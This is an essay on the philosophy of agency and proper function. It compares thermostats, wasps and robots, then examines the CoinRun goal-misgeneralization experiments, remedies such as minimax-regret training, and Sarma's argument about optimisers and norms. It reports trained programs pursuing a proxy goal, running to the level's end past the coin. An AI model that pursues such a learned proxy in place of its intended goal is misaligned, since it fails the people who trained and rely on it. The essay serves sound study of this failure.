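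The wasp feeds, heals and keeps her body going, so she is an agent by the self-maintenance criterion even though she can't break out of her routine. The routine itself fits the criterion slightly less well, because the cricket is for her larvae, and a wasp whose burrows all stayed empty might live just as long. An empty burrow is therefore a failure of reproduction rather than of self-maintenance. The selection account explains this more easily, and a defender of self-maintenance would have to extend the account from the single wasp to her lineage.

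This view captures something important about what living things have at stake, but it makes "agent" a poor word for sorting machines because it classifies nearly all of them the same way. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) distinguish autonomy in *means*, finding a way to a goal that somebody has set, from autonomy in *ends*, generating one's own goals. The kitchen robot has some autonomy in means and none in ends.

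### Would it change its ways?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a more recent criterion that an experimenter can test for. It defines an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A summary of the paper contrasts such a system with a rock that happens to be the right size to reduce the flow of water through a pipe. The rock would not grow if the pipe were wider.

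The summary's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares on an icy floor, with cheese to its left or right. To add some numbers, suppose the cheese is on the right 80% of the time, and a mouse that slips ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. If it slips 10% of the time, choosing right gets it the cheese with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and choosing left with probability 0.26. If the floor is icier and it slips 75% of the time, choosing right gives 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35, and choosing left gives 0.65. A mouse that has learned how slippery the new floor is should therefore choose left, because it will probably slide to the right, where the cheese usually is.

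The method uses two kinds of variable. The first kind describes a single run of the experiment, and includes the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets cheese. The second kind, *mechanism* variables, describes what governs the first, and includes the mouse's policy, the iciness of the floor and where the cheese tends to be. The experimenter changes the iciness, keeps where the cheese tends to be fixed, and checks whether the policy changes. Next she makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. If the policy then stops responding to the ice, the mouse cared about the ice only for the sake of the cheese. The experiment can therefore reveal a system's goal as well as whether it is an agent.

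The same kind of experiment can be done on a thermostat. Suppose an electrician fits a relay the wrong way round, so that the heater runs when the thermostat's contacts are open and stops when they are closed. It is 0 °C outside. If the room is a little too cold, the contacts close, the heater stops and the room cools to 0 °C. If the room is a little too warm, the contacts open and the heater warms it to 30 °C. The thermostat now drives the room away from the temperature on the dial, and will keep doing so for as long as it is connected. It follows a fixed rule, which appears to pursue a goal only when the heater is wired the right way.

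A programmed heating system could pass the test that its predecessor failed. Starting at 20 °C, the program might keep the contacts closed for 15 minutes, while the room cools by 0.5 °C, and then open for 15 minutes, while the room warms by 0.25 °C. Since the room warms when the contacts are open, the program could then reverse its rule. This would take only modest programming. Either such a program is a very simple agent, or the criterion leaves out something that people expect of agents.

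The wasp fails the test in this routine, because she keeps leaving the cricket at the edge of the burrow even when that no longer gets it inside. Fabre's more flexible wasps pass. Pettit's description of the kitchen robot doesn't settle whether it would pass. If somebody swapped the cables to its wheels, it might learn to steer the other way, or it might keep driving into a cupboard.

One difficulty is that the factory would have built a different thermostat if heaters worked differently, so the thermostat and its designers together adapt even though the thermostat alone does not. A reader commenting on the summary of *Discovering Agents* finds it counterintuitive to treat a system together with the process that created it as an agent. The same reader objects that some mechanisms can't be experimented on, and that a mechanism nobody can change, and which can be observed only through its results,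 may be the modeller's invention. According to the summary itself, what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeller chose. These problems don't arise for a thermostat on a wall, because anyone can see where the device ends and rewire the heater.

### Where recent papers put the thermostat

Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly deny that a thermostat is an agent, though for different reasons. Miehling and colleagues build on the adaptation criterion. Their *functional agency* requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. In their comparison, the thermostat reacts to temperature but doesn't adapt, and it has no model of outcomes because the physics is in the room and the designer's understanding of it is only implicit in the device. An industrial robotic gripper that updates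 its grasp after failures meets all three requirements to a degree, as do an autonomous car, a large language model and a human. They also exclude anything that achieves its outcomes entirely by accident.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, start from how a system processes information, because they think that behaviour can mislead. The best poker player may lose through bad luck, and her loss doesn't show that she plays badly. They define three classes:

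1. A Class I system has no memory. Its output is its input, scaled up or down, with some noise.
2. A Class II system transforms its input by a fixed rule, and may hold an internal state that depends on past inputs.
3. A Class III system changes the rule itself as a result of its own earlier outputs.

Only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III does not guarantee agency. Kagan and colleagues put simple on/off thermostats in Class I but list "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch a heater fully on or fully off, under Class II. The room thermostat with a switching band clearly belongs in Class II. At 20 °C its contacts may be open or closed, depending on whether the room was last too warm or too cold, so it has a small memory. Class I also requires that the input can be worked out from the output, but "on" does not give the exact temperature. The "thermostatic switch"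 they simulate for Class I turns on and off at regular intervals whatever its input, so it is more like a timer. Their conclusion still holds, because neither kind of thermostat alters its own rule.

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, report that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook of artificial intelligence lists several kinds of agent in order of sophistication. A thermostat is a *simple reflex agent*, which follows fixed rules about what it currently senses, and so is a robot vacuum cleaner that turns whenever it hits something. A vacuum cleaner that remembers where it has been is a step higher, and a robot taxi that compares routes is higher again. Adlam and colleagues need a stricter notion for their argument about physics, in which an agent must build a model of the world, use it to compare the consequences of different actions,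 and reliably choose the best. They don't claim that this is the only correct concept, and they say they are not trying to explain what makes a thermostat "agent-like" in a broad and metaphorical sense. So they needn't disagree with the textbook about the facts about thermostats.

Other recent definitions are even stricter. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) requires a measurable effect on the surroundings, awareness of state that persists between interactions, and adaptive goals that the system pursues by planning several steps ahead. A thermostat with a fixed set point doesn't meet this definition, and the kitchen robot may not either if it deals with each spoon as it comes. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, requires all five of perception, intent, constraint, feedback and a capacity to weigh what matters at the moment.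 A thermostat isn't an agent by that standard because it never weighs whether heating the room is worth doing now.

Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system is an agent depends on a *reference frame*, which settles where the system's boundary lies, what counts as the source of an action, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting. A thermostat adapts if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in its rule counts, because it always responds in the same way to the same input and state. Kagan and colleagues object that this turns agency into a property of the observer's perspective. That objection is overstated, because once someone has chosen a frame, the facts about the thermostat determine whether it is an agent in that frame. Abel and colleagues also overstate their case when they call the choice of frame arbitrary. Someone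 who wants to know whether a heating system will cope with a reversed relay has a good reason to count only a change of rule as adaptation.

The table applies the main views to all three cases. Most of the verdicts on the wasp and the robot come from applying a criterion to a case that its proponents did not discuss.

| View | Thermostat with a metal strip | Wasp with the moved cricket | Kitchen robot |
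|---|---|---|---|
| Pettit's 2009 tests | No, because its pattern depends on one mechanism | No, because her pattern fails in a new context | Yes |
| Dennett's intentional stance | Barely, since a goal adds little to the designer's rule | Partly, until somebody moves the cricket | Yes |
| Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde | No | Yes, as a living thing | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | No | Not in this routine | Only if it adjusts when its actions have new effects |
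| Kagan and colleagues (necessary condition only) | Fails | Passes, if her nervous system changes its own rules | Passes only if its own activity changes its rules |
| Adlam and colleagues | No | Her routine gives no sign of it | Only if it compares possible actions |

The thermostat does badly in every row, but it could be in perfect working order in all of them. The robot raises the opposite problem, since it may be an agent only while it works. If a falling pan smashes its camera, it is still supposed to tidy the kitchen, and its owner will rightly call it broken. But it no longer has reliable representations to guide it, and predictions based on its goal will fail. Dennett would presumably say that it has stopped being an agent until someone repairs it. It is less clear how Pettit's formula applies. He lists a charged battery among the suitable conditions, so a robot with a flat battery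 remains an agent. Since the battery and the camera are both inside the robot, he would need a reason to treat a smashed camera differently. The most likely reason is that charging the battery restores what the robot could already do, while a robot without a camera has lost part of the organisation that made it an agent.

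## The game-player that learned the wrong goal: proper function in a trained system

An engineer gave the kitchen robot its camera so that it could find spoons, which is why a smashed camera counts as a fault. With a trained system, engineers choose a task and a method of training, but the training determines what each inner part does. The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought this difference in origin mattered a great deal.

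In a thermostat, the bend of the metal strip indicates the temperature, and the strip operates the switch because a designer knew this. According to Dretske, learning can give an internal state its role without a designer who knows what the state indicates. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. When a red pellet is in view, the bird's visual system enters a certain state, which at first has no particular connection with pecking. The bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good, and the state gradually comes to trigger pecking. It gets this role because it occurred when red pellets were in view while the bird was learning.

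Dretske held that a system's output is an action if it meets three conditions:

1. Internal states of some type go together with a feature of the surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in those states.
3. It learns this partly because the states go together with that feature.

The thermostat meets only the indication condition, since it never learned anything. Dennett objected that it isn't clear why the connection has to come from learning and not from evolution or design. One answer is that otherwise thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, would be agents. Butlin finds that answer unsatisfying but grants Dretske the learning requirement for the sake of argument.

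### Functions from training

Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Butlin points out that this is surprising, since Dretske's 1988 book mentions learning in artificial neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and the strengths of the connections are its *weights*. Training uses feedback to change the weights, keeping combinations that have good effects and discarding others.

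Butlin argues that training is enough like natural selection to produce functions. In both, a feature persists because of its effects, and its function is to produce those effects. His example is AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Suppose a pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, and training preserves the weights that make this pattern produce the label "panda". Those weights then have the function of labelling pandas correctly, although no engineer chose them.

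He accepts that persisting because of an effect isn't always enough to give something a function. A gas leak that goes unmended because it poisons repairers isn't supposed to poison them. He follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in simply counting both natural selection and learning from feedback as sources of functions. He thinks it also helps that ways of learning have functions, because evolution or a designer produced them.

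Having parts with functions doesn't give a system a goal. AlexNet meets all three of Dretske's conditions, yet Butlin denies that it is an agent. It learned by *supervised learning*, in which the feedback supplies the correct answer for each picture, and its answers had no effect on which picture came next. In *reinforcement learning*, a system receives only a numerical reward, and each action affects the situation it faces next. It may have to take an action that brings no reward now to reach a situation where it can get more. On Butlin's account, a system has a goal only if its learning was sensitive to whether actions were useful in this way.

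A program trained by supervised learning to copy an expert game-player's moves would therefore not be an agent, even if it played identically. He argued in 2022 that language models trained only to predict the next word were not agents either. But a system trained by reinforcement learning remains an agent after engineers freeze its weights, because its history still explains what it does.

### The coin at the right-hand end

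In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing how well programs cope with levels they haven't seen. A character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to a single coin at the far right. The level ends when the character dies, gets the coin or runs out of time. Only getting the coin earns a reward.

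Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the game to demonstrate a failure in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They trained a network on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. Its only input was the pixels on the screen, and the coin, worth 10 points, always stood against the wall at the right-hand end. Then they put the coin in random places the character could reach. The network still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

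The trained program still got many coins by bumping into them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their program on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that only moved right, choosing at random between running and two kinds of diagonal move, got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the small difference to the trained program's skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the trained program jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their program with one that treated the coin as invisible. Their program missed the coin less often, so the coin may have attracted it a little.

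The researchers also tested whether the program was heading for the wall or just heading right. When they let the character pass through the end wall, it kept going right all 114 times it got there. The network had two parts, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated the reward still to come and guided the actor's training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. So the actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin.

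When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the program became much better at pursuing it, and more random placement helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for a program to collect coins anywhere.

The 2% result is striking because a program that always runs right would lose so little reward when the coin is moved in only 2% of the levels. If it happened to pick up 55.5% of the moved coins, as the crude program did, it would miss the other 44.5% and lose about 0.9% of the available reward.

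### Work since 2025

A loss that small can also go uncorrected. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove this for a general version of the problem, which they illustrate with a mouse in a maze whose cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose total reward in a maze runs from 0 to 1, and the corner and the cheese require different routes in only 1% of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. Training never finds exactly the best rule, and if it stops anywhere within 0.02 of the best average reward, it may stop at the corner rule. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on which rules a network learns most easily, and in CoinRun 2% was enough to prevent most of the misgeneralization.

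Their remedy is to train on the levels with the most *regret*, the gap between the reward the program gets and the most it could have got there. If the mouse ignores the cheese, regret is high wherever the cheese is far from the corner, so training concentrates on those mazes. They prove that a program within a small margin of the best possible by this standard will stay within that margin in any later mixture of the same levels. Existing training methods only approximate this ideal, and in their experiments these methods still sometimes produced the wrong goal, though less often than ordinary training did. The remedy also depends on somebody being able to build levels that reveal the wrong goal and to reward the right behaviour in them.

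Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goals programs pursue when training does not determine them. They trained 108 programs to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, some to reach one object and others to reach two in sequence. They then tested each program on 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair. The programs' choices were mostly consistent, although nothing in training required this. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each program and used the scores to predict which of two objects the program would reach more often. They were right for 89.73% of the pairs they had held back.

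Shape influenced the choices more than colour did, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second, even for features that the second object lacked. Langosco and colleagues had found a stronger preference for colour in a maze program trained to reach a yellow line. Given a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. So networks don't seem to favour shape or colour as a general rule, and the order of training can matter as much as the final task.

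### Did the program malfunction?

Suppose the trained program runs past a coin halfway along a level and stops at the end. Whether it has malfunctioned depends on whether we judge it by the designers' purpose, the reward or the behaviour that training reinforced.

Cobbe and colleagues write that the purpose of each level is to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level". If the program is for collecting coins wherever they are, it isn't fit for its purpose, because it had the skills to reach the coin and didn't collect it. The problem is then a poor design, as with the thermostat whose manufacturer put a warm transformer next to the sensor, since no part of the program has broken and every copy would do the same. If the program is only for levels like those in the original game, a coin in the middle is an abnormal condition and nothing is wrong with the program. The stated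 purpose fits both readings, since Cobbe and colleagues had no reason to choose between them. Langosco and colleagues add a further complication, because they set out to demonstrate the failure, and the program served that purpose very well.

The reward specifies success more clearly. It is 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else, so running past the coin is a failure wherever the coin is. But the reward doesn't include normal conditions, so a sound program in an impossible level gets the same zero as a bad program in an easy one. Regret separates these two cases, because it is zero in the impossible level and high when the program leaves an easy coin behind. Even regret doesn't distinguish a badly trained program from a damaged one.

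The rule also differs from the rewards that the program actually received. Because the coin was always at the right-hand end, those rewards fitted "reach the right-hand end" and "get the coin" equally well. Armstrong and colleagues tested a proprietary method from their company that compares the training levels with unrewarded views of the new ones and produces candidate goals. It produced both of these goals, and a person had to choose between them. After further training on the chosen goal, the program got the coin in 71.70% of the levels.

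If we judge by what training reinforced, we get a third verdict. Training preserved a disposition to run and jump to the right because running right led to the coin. On the selection account, the disposition's function depends on why it persisted. Getting the coin is a better candidate for that function than just reaching the end, because touching the coin triggered the reward and touching the wall did nothing. So the disposition's function is to get the coin by running right, and a coin at the right-hand end is one of its normal conditions. When the coin is elsewhere, the program fails without malfunctioning, like a healthy sperm cell that never meets an egg.

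The table includes two more cases for comparison. In one, the coin has been moved, and the program bumps into it on its way to the end of the level. In the other, a copying error has damaged the weights, and the program runs into lava on an ordinary level.

| Standard | Runs past a moved coin | Bumps into a moved coin | Damaged copy runs into lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' purpose, covering coins anywhere | Fails through poor design | Accidental success | Malfunction |
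| Designers' purpose, covering original levels only | In order, in abnormal conditions | In order, in abnormal conditions | Malfunction |
| Reward rule | Fails, for whatever reason | Succeeds, for whatever reason | Fails, for whatever reason |
| Reinforced behaviour | In order, in abnormal conditions | Accidental success | Malfunction |

The difference between the two failures matters to an engineer because they need different fixes. Loading a clean copy of the weights would fix the damaged program but not the one that runs past coins, because its clean copy does the same. That program needs different training. For someone who wants to collect coins in new levels, though, it hardly matters that the program works properly by the standard of its own history.

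On Butlin's account of goals, the program as a whole has the goal of greater reward because it learned by reinforcement learning. It misses that goal when it leaves the coin behind, though its weights may be working just as they should. Langosco and colleagues instead infer a goal from what the program does in the new levels, and call going right its "behavioral objective". Both accounts can be useful despite their different conclusions about the program's goal, since going right is the better guide to its next move and reward better explains how it came to move that way.

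### Was it right by accident in training?

Before anyone moved the coin, the program reliably got it, and got past obstacles by skill rather than luck. Langosco and colleagues contrast this with a program that has merely memorised one route. They constructed paths on a 20 × 20 grid and calculated whether a goal or a set of fixed reactions explained each path better. For a path that led efficiently to where the goal used to be, the probability that it was goal-directed was 0.9999. For a path that wandered at random until it met the memorised route, it was 0.07. The CoinRun program's behaviour resembles the first path, because it moves efficiently towards a destination that is out of date.

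The disposition to run right also wasn't due to luck in one training run, since repeated training from different random starting points produced the same behaviour. It was also unlikely to vanish, as a loose chip in a thermostat would. So its success in training was not accidental in its result, origin or persistence.

The program would have made much the same moves if the coin had been somewhere else, but that alone doesn't make its success an accident. A heart would go on beating if orange juice ran through it, and nobody thinks it circulates blood by accident. Both the program and the heart depend on a normal condition that they don't check. The program deserves credit for reaching the end of the level, but it didn't *find* the coin. The coin was there because the people who built the levels put it there, much as a recorded heating schedule can keep a room at 20 °C only because somebody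 forecast the weather correctly.

### Judging by a norm and responding to one

People apply all these standards to the program from outside, and none implies that the program treats passing the coin as a mistake. In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) argues more generally that we can judge optimisation-based systems by norms, but that such systems cannot respond to norms. A courtroom recording and a witness may produce the same true sentence, but only the witness has a duty to tell the truth and can keep or break it.

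Sarma's main target is language models trained with human feedback. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns from the rankings to give each answer a single score, and reinforcement learning then pushes the first model towards answers that score highly. Butlin holds that reinforcement learning can turn a system into an agent, but Sarma argues that this kind of optimisation rules agency out, because an agent must meet two conditions. It must treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no benefit can justify crossing them. It must also be able to stop at such a boundary without first calculating whether stopping is worthwhile.

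Calculation is banned because it leads to a regress. A system whose reasoning has gone wrong can't safely use that reasoning to detect the fault, and a second process that checked the first would need a third to check it. Sarma therefore wants something like a watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts a computer when the main program hangs, but built into the agent. Optimisation supposedly rules this out. If accuracy is worth 100 points, a system with a single score will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction, and a system that always produces its highest-scoring output never just stops.

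An obvious objection is that evolution also has a single score, reproductive success, yet it produced people. Sarma replies that selection made humans "adaptation-executors rather than fitness-maximizers". People act through mechanisms that selection produced, and those mechanisms don't track fitness.

This is a good reply, but it applies equally well to the CoinRun program. Training scored the program only on coins, yet it runs past them. When it plays, its actor follows dispositions left by training rather than working out which move would earn the most reward. Langosco and colleagues draw the same comparison with evolution, which favoured descendants and produced people who care about food and love. So the use of a single score in training doesn't show that the finished system weighs everything on a single scale, an inference Sarma's argument depends on.

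Sarma could answer that a finished language model still chooses its words by their scores. But those scores aren't the rewards from training, and with enough ingenuity we can describe almost any system as maximising something. Sarma makes the same point against a theory on which brains minimise a quantity called free energy, objecting that optimisation is merely a very flexible way of describing behaviour. If that objection holds for brains, it also holds for networks. Training does adjust a network's weights directly, while selection affects a brain only through genes, so training may leave less room for mechanisms that don't serve what the system was optimised for. But that is a difference of degree, and the argument is supposed to hold for any optimiser of any size.

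The two conditions also seem too broad. A heating cut-out stops the heater at a fixed temperature, whatever the thermostat is doing, and compares no rewards. If we count the cut-out as part of the heating system, the system has an absolute boundary and a means of stopping at it, yet it surely isn't responding to a norm. Sarma can exclude it by insisting that the alarm must detect a violation of a norm and not just a high temperature. But then the account depends mainly on the idea of detecting that something is *wrong*, which the two conditions don't explain.

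The conclusion still holds for the CoinRun program, but for a simpler reason. Its critic's estimates were practically the same with or without a coin in view, so a missed coin could not show up in them as a loss. A program trained with some randomly placed coins would do better, but going after a coin isn't the same as recognising a mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention a 2024 study of agents that detect unfamiliar situations and may ask an expert what to do, with a penalty for asking. A program that stopped beside a moved coin and asked whether it was meant to collect the coin would be much closer to responding to a norm, and engineers might well produce such a program by optimisation.
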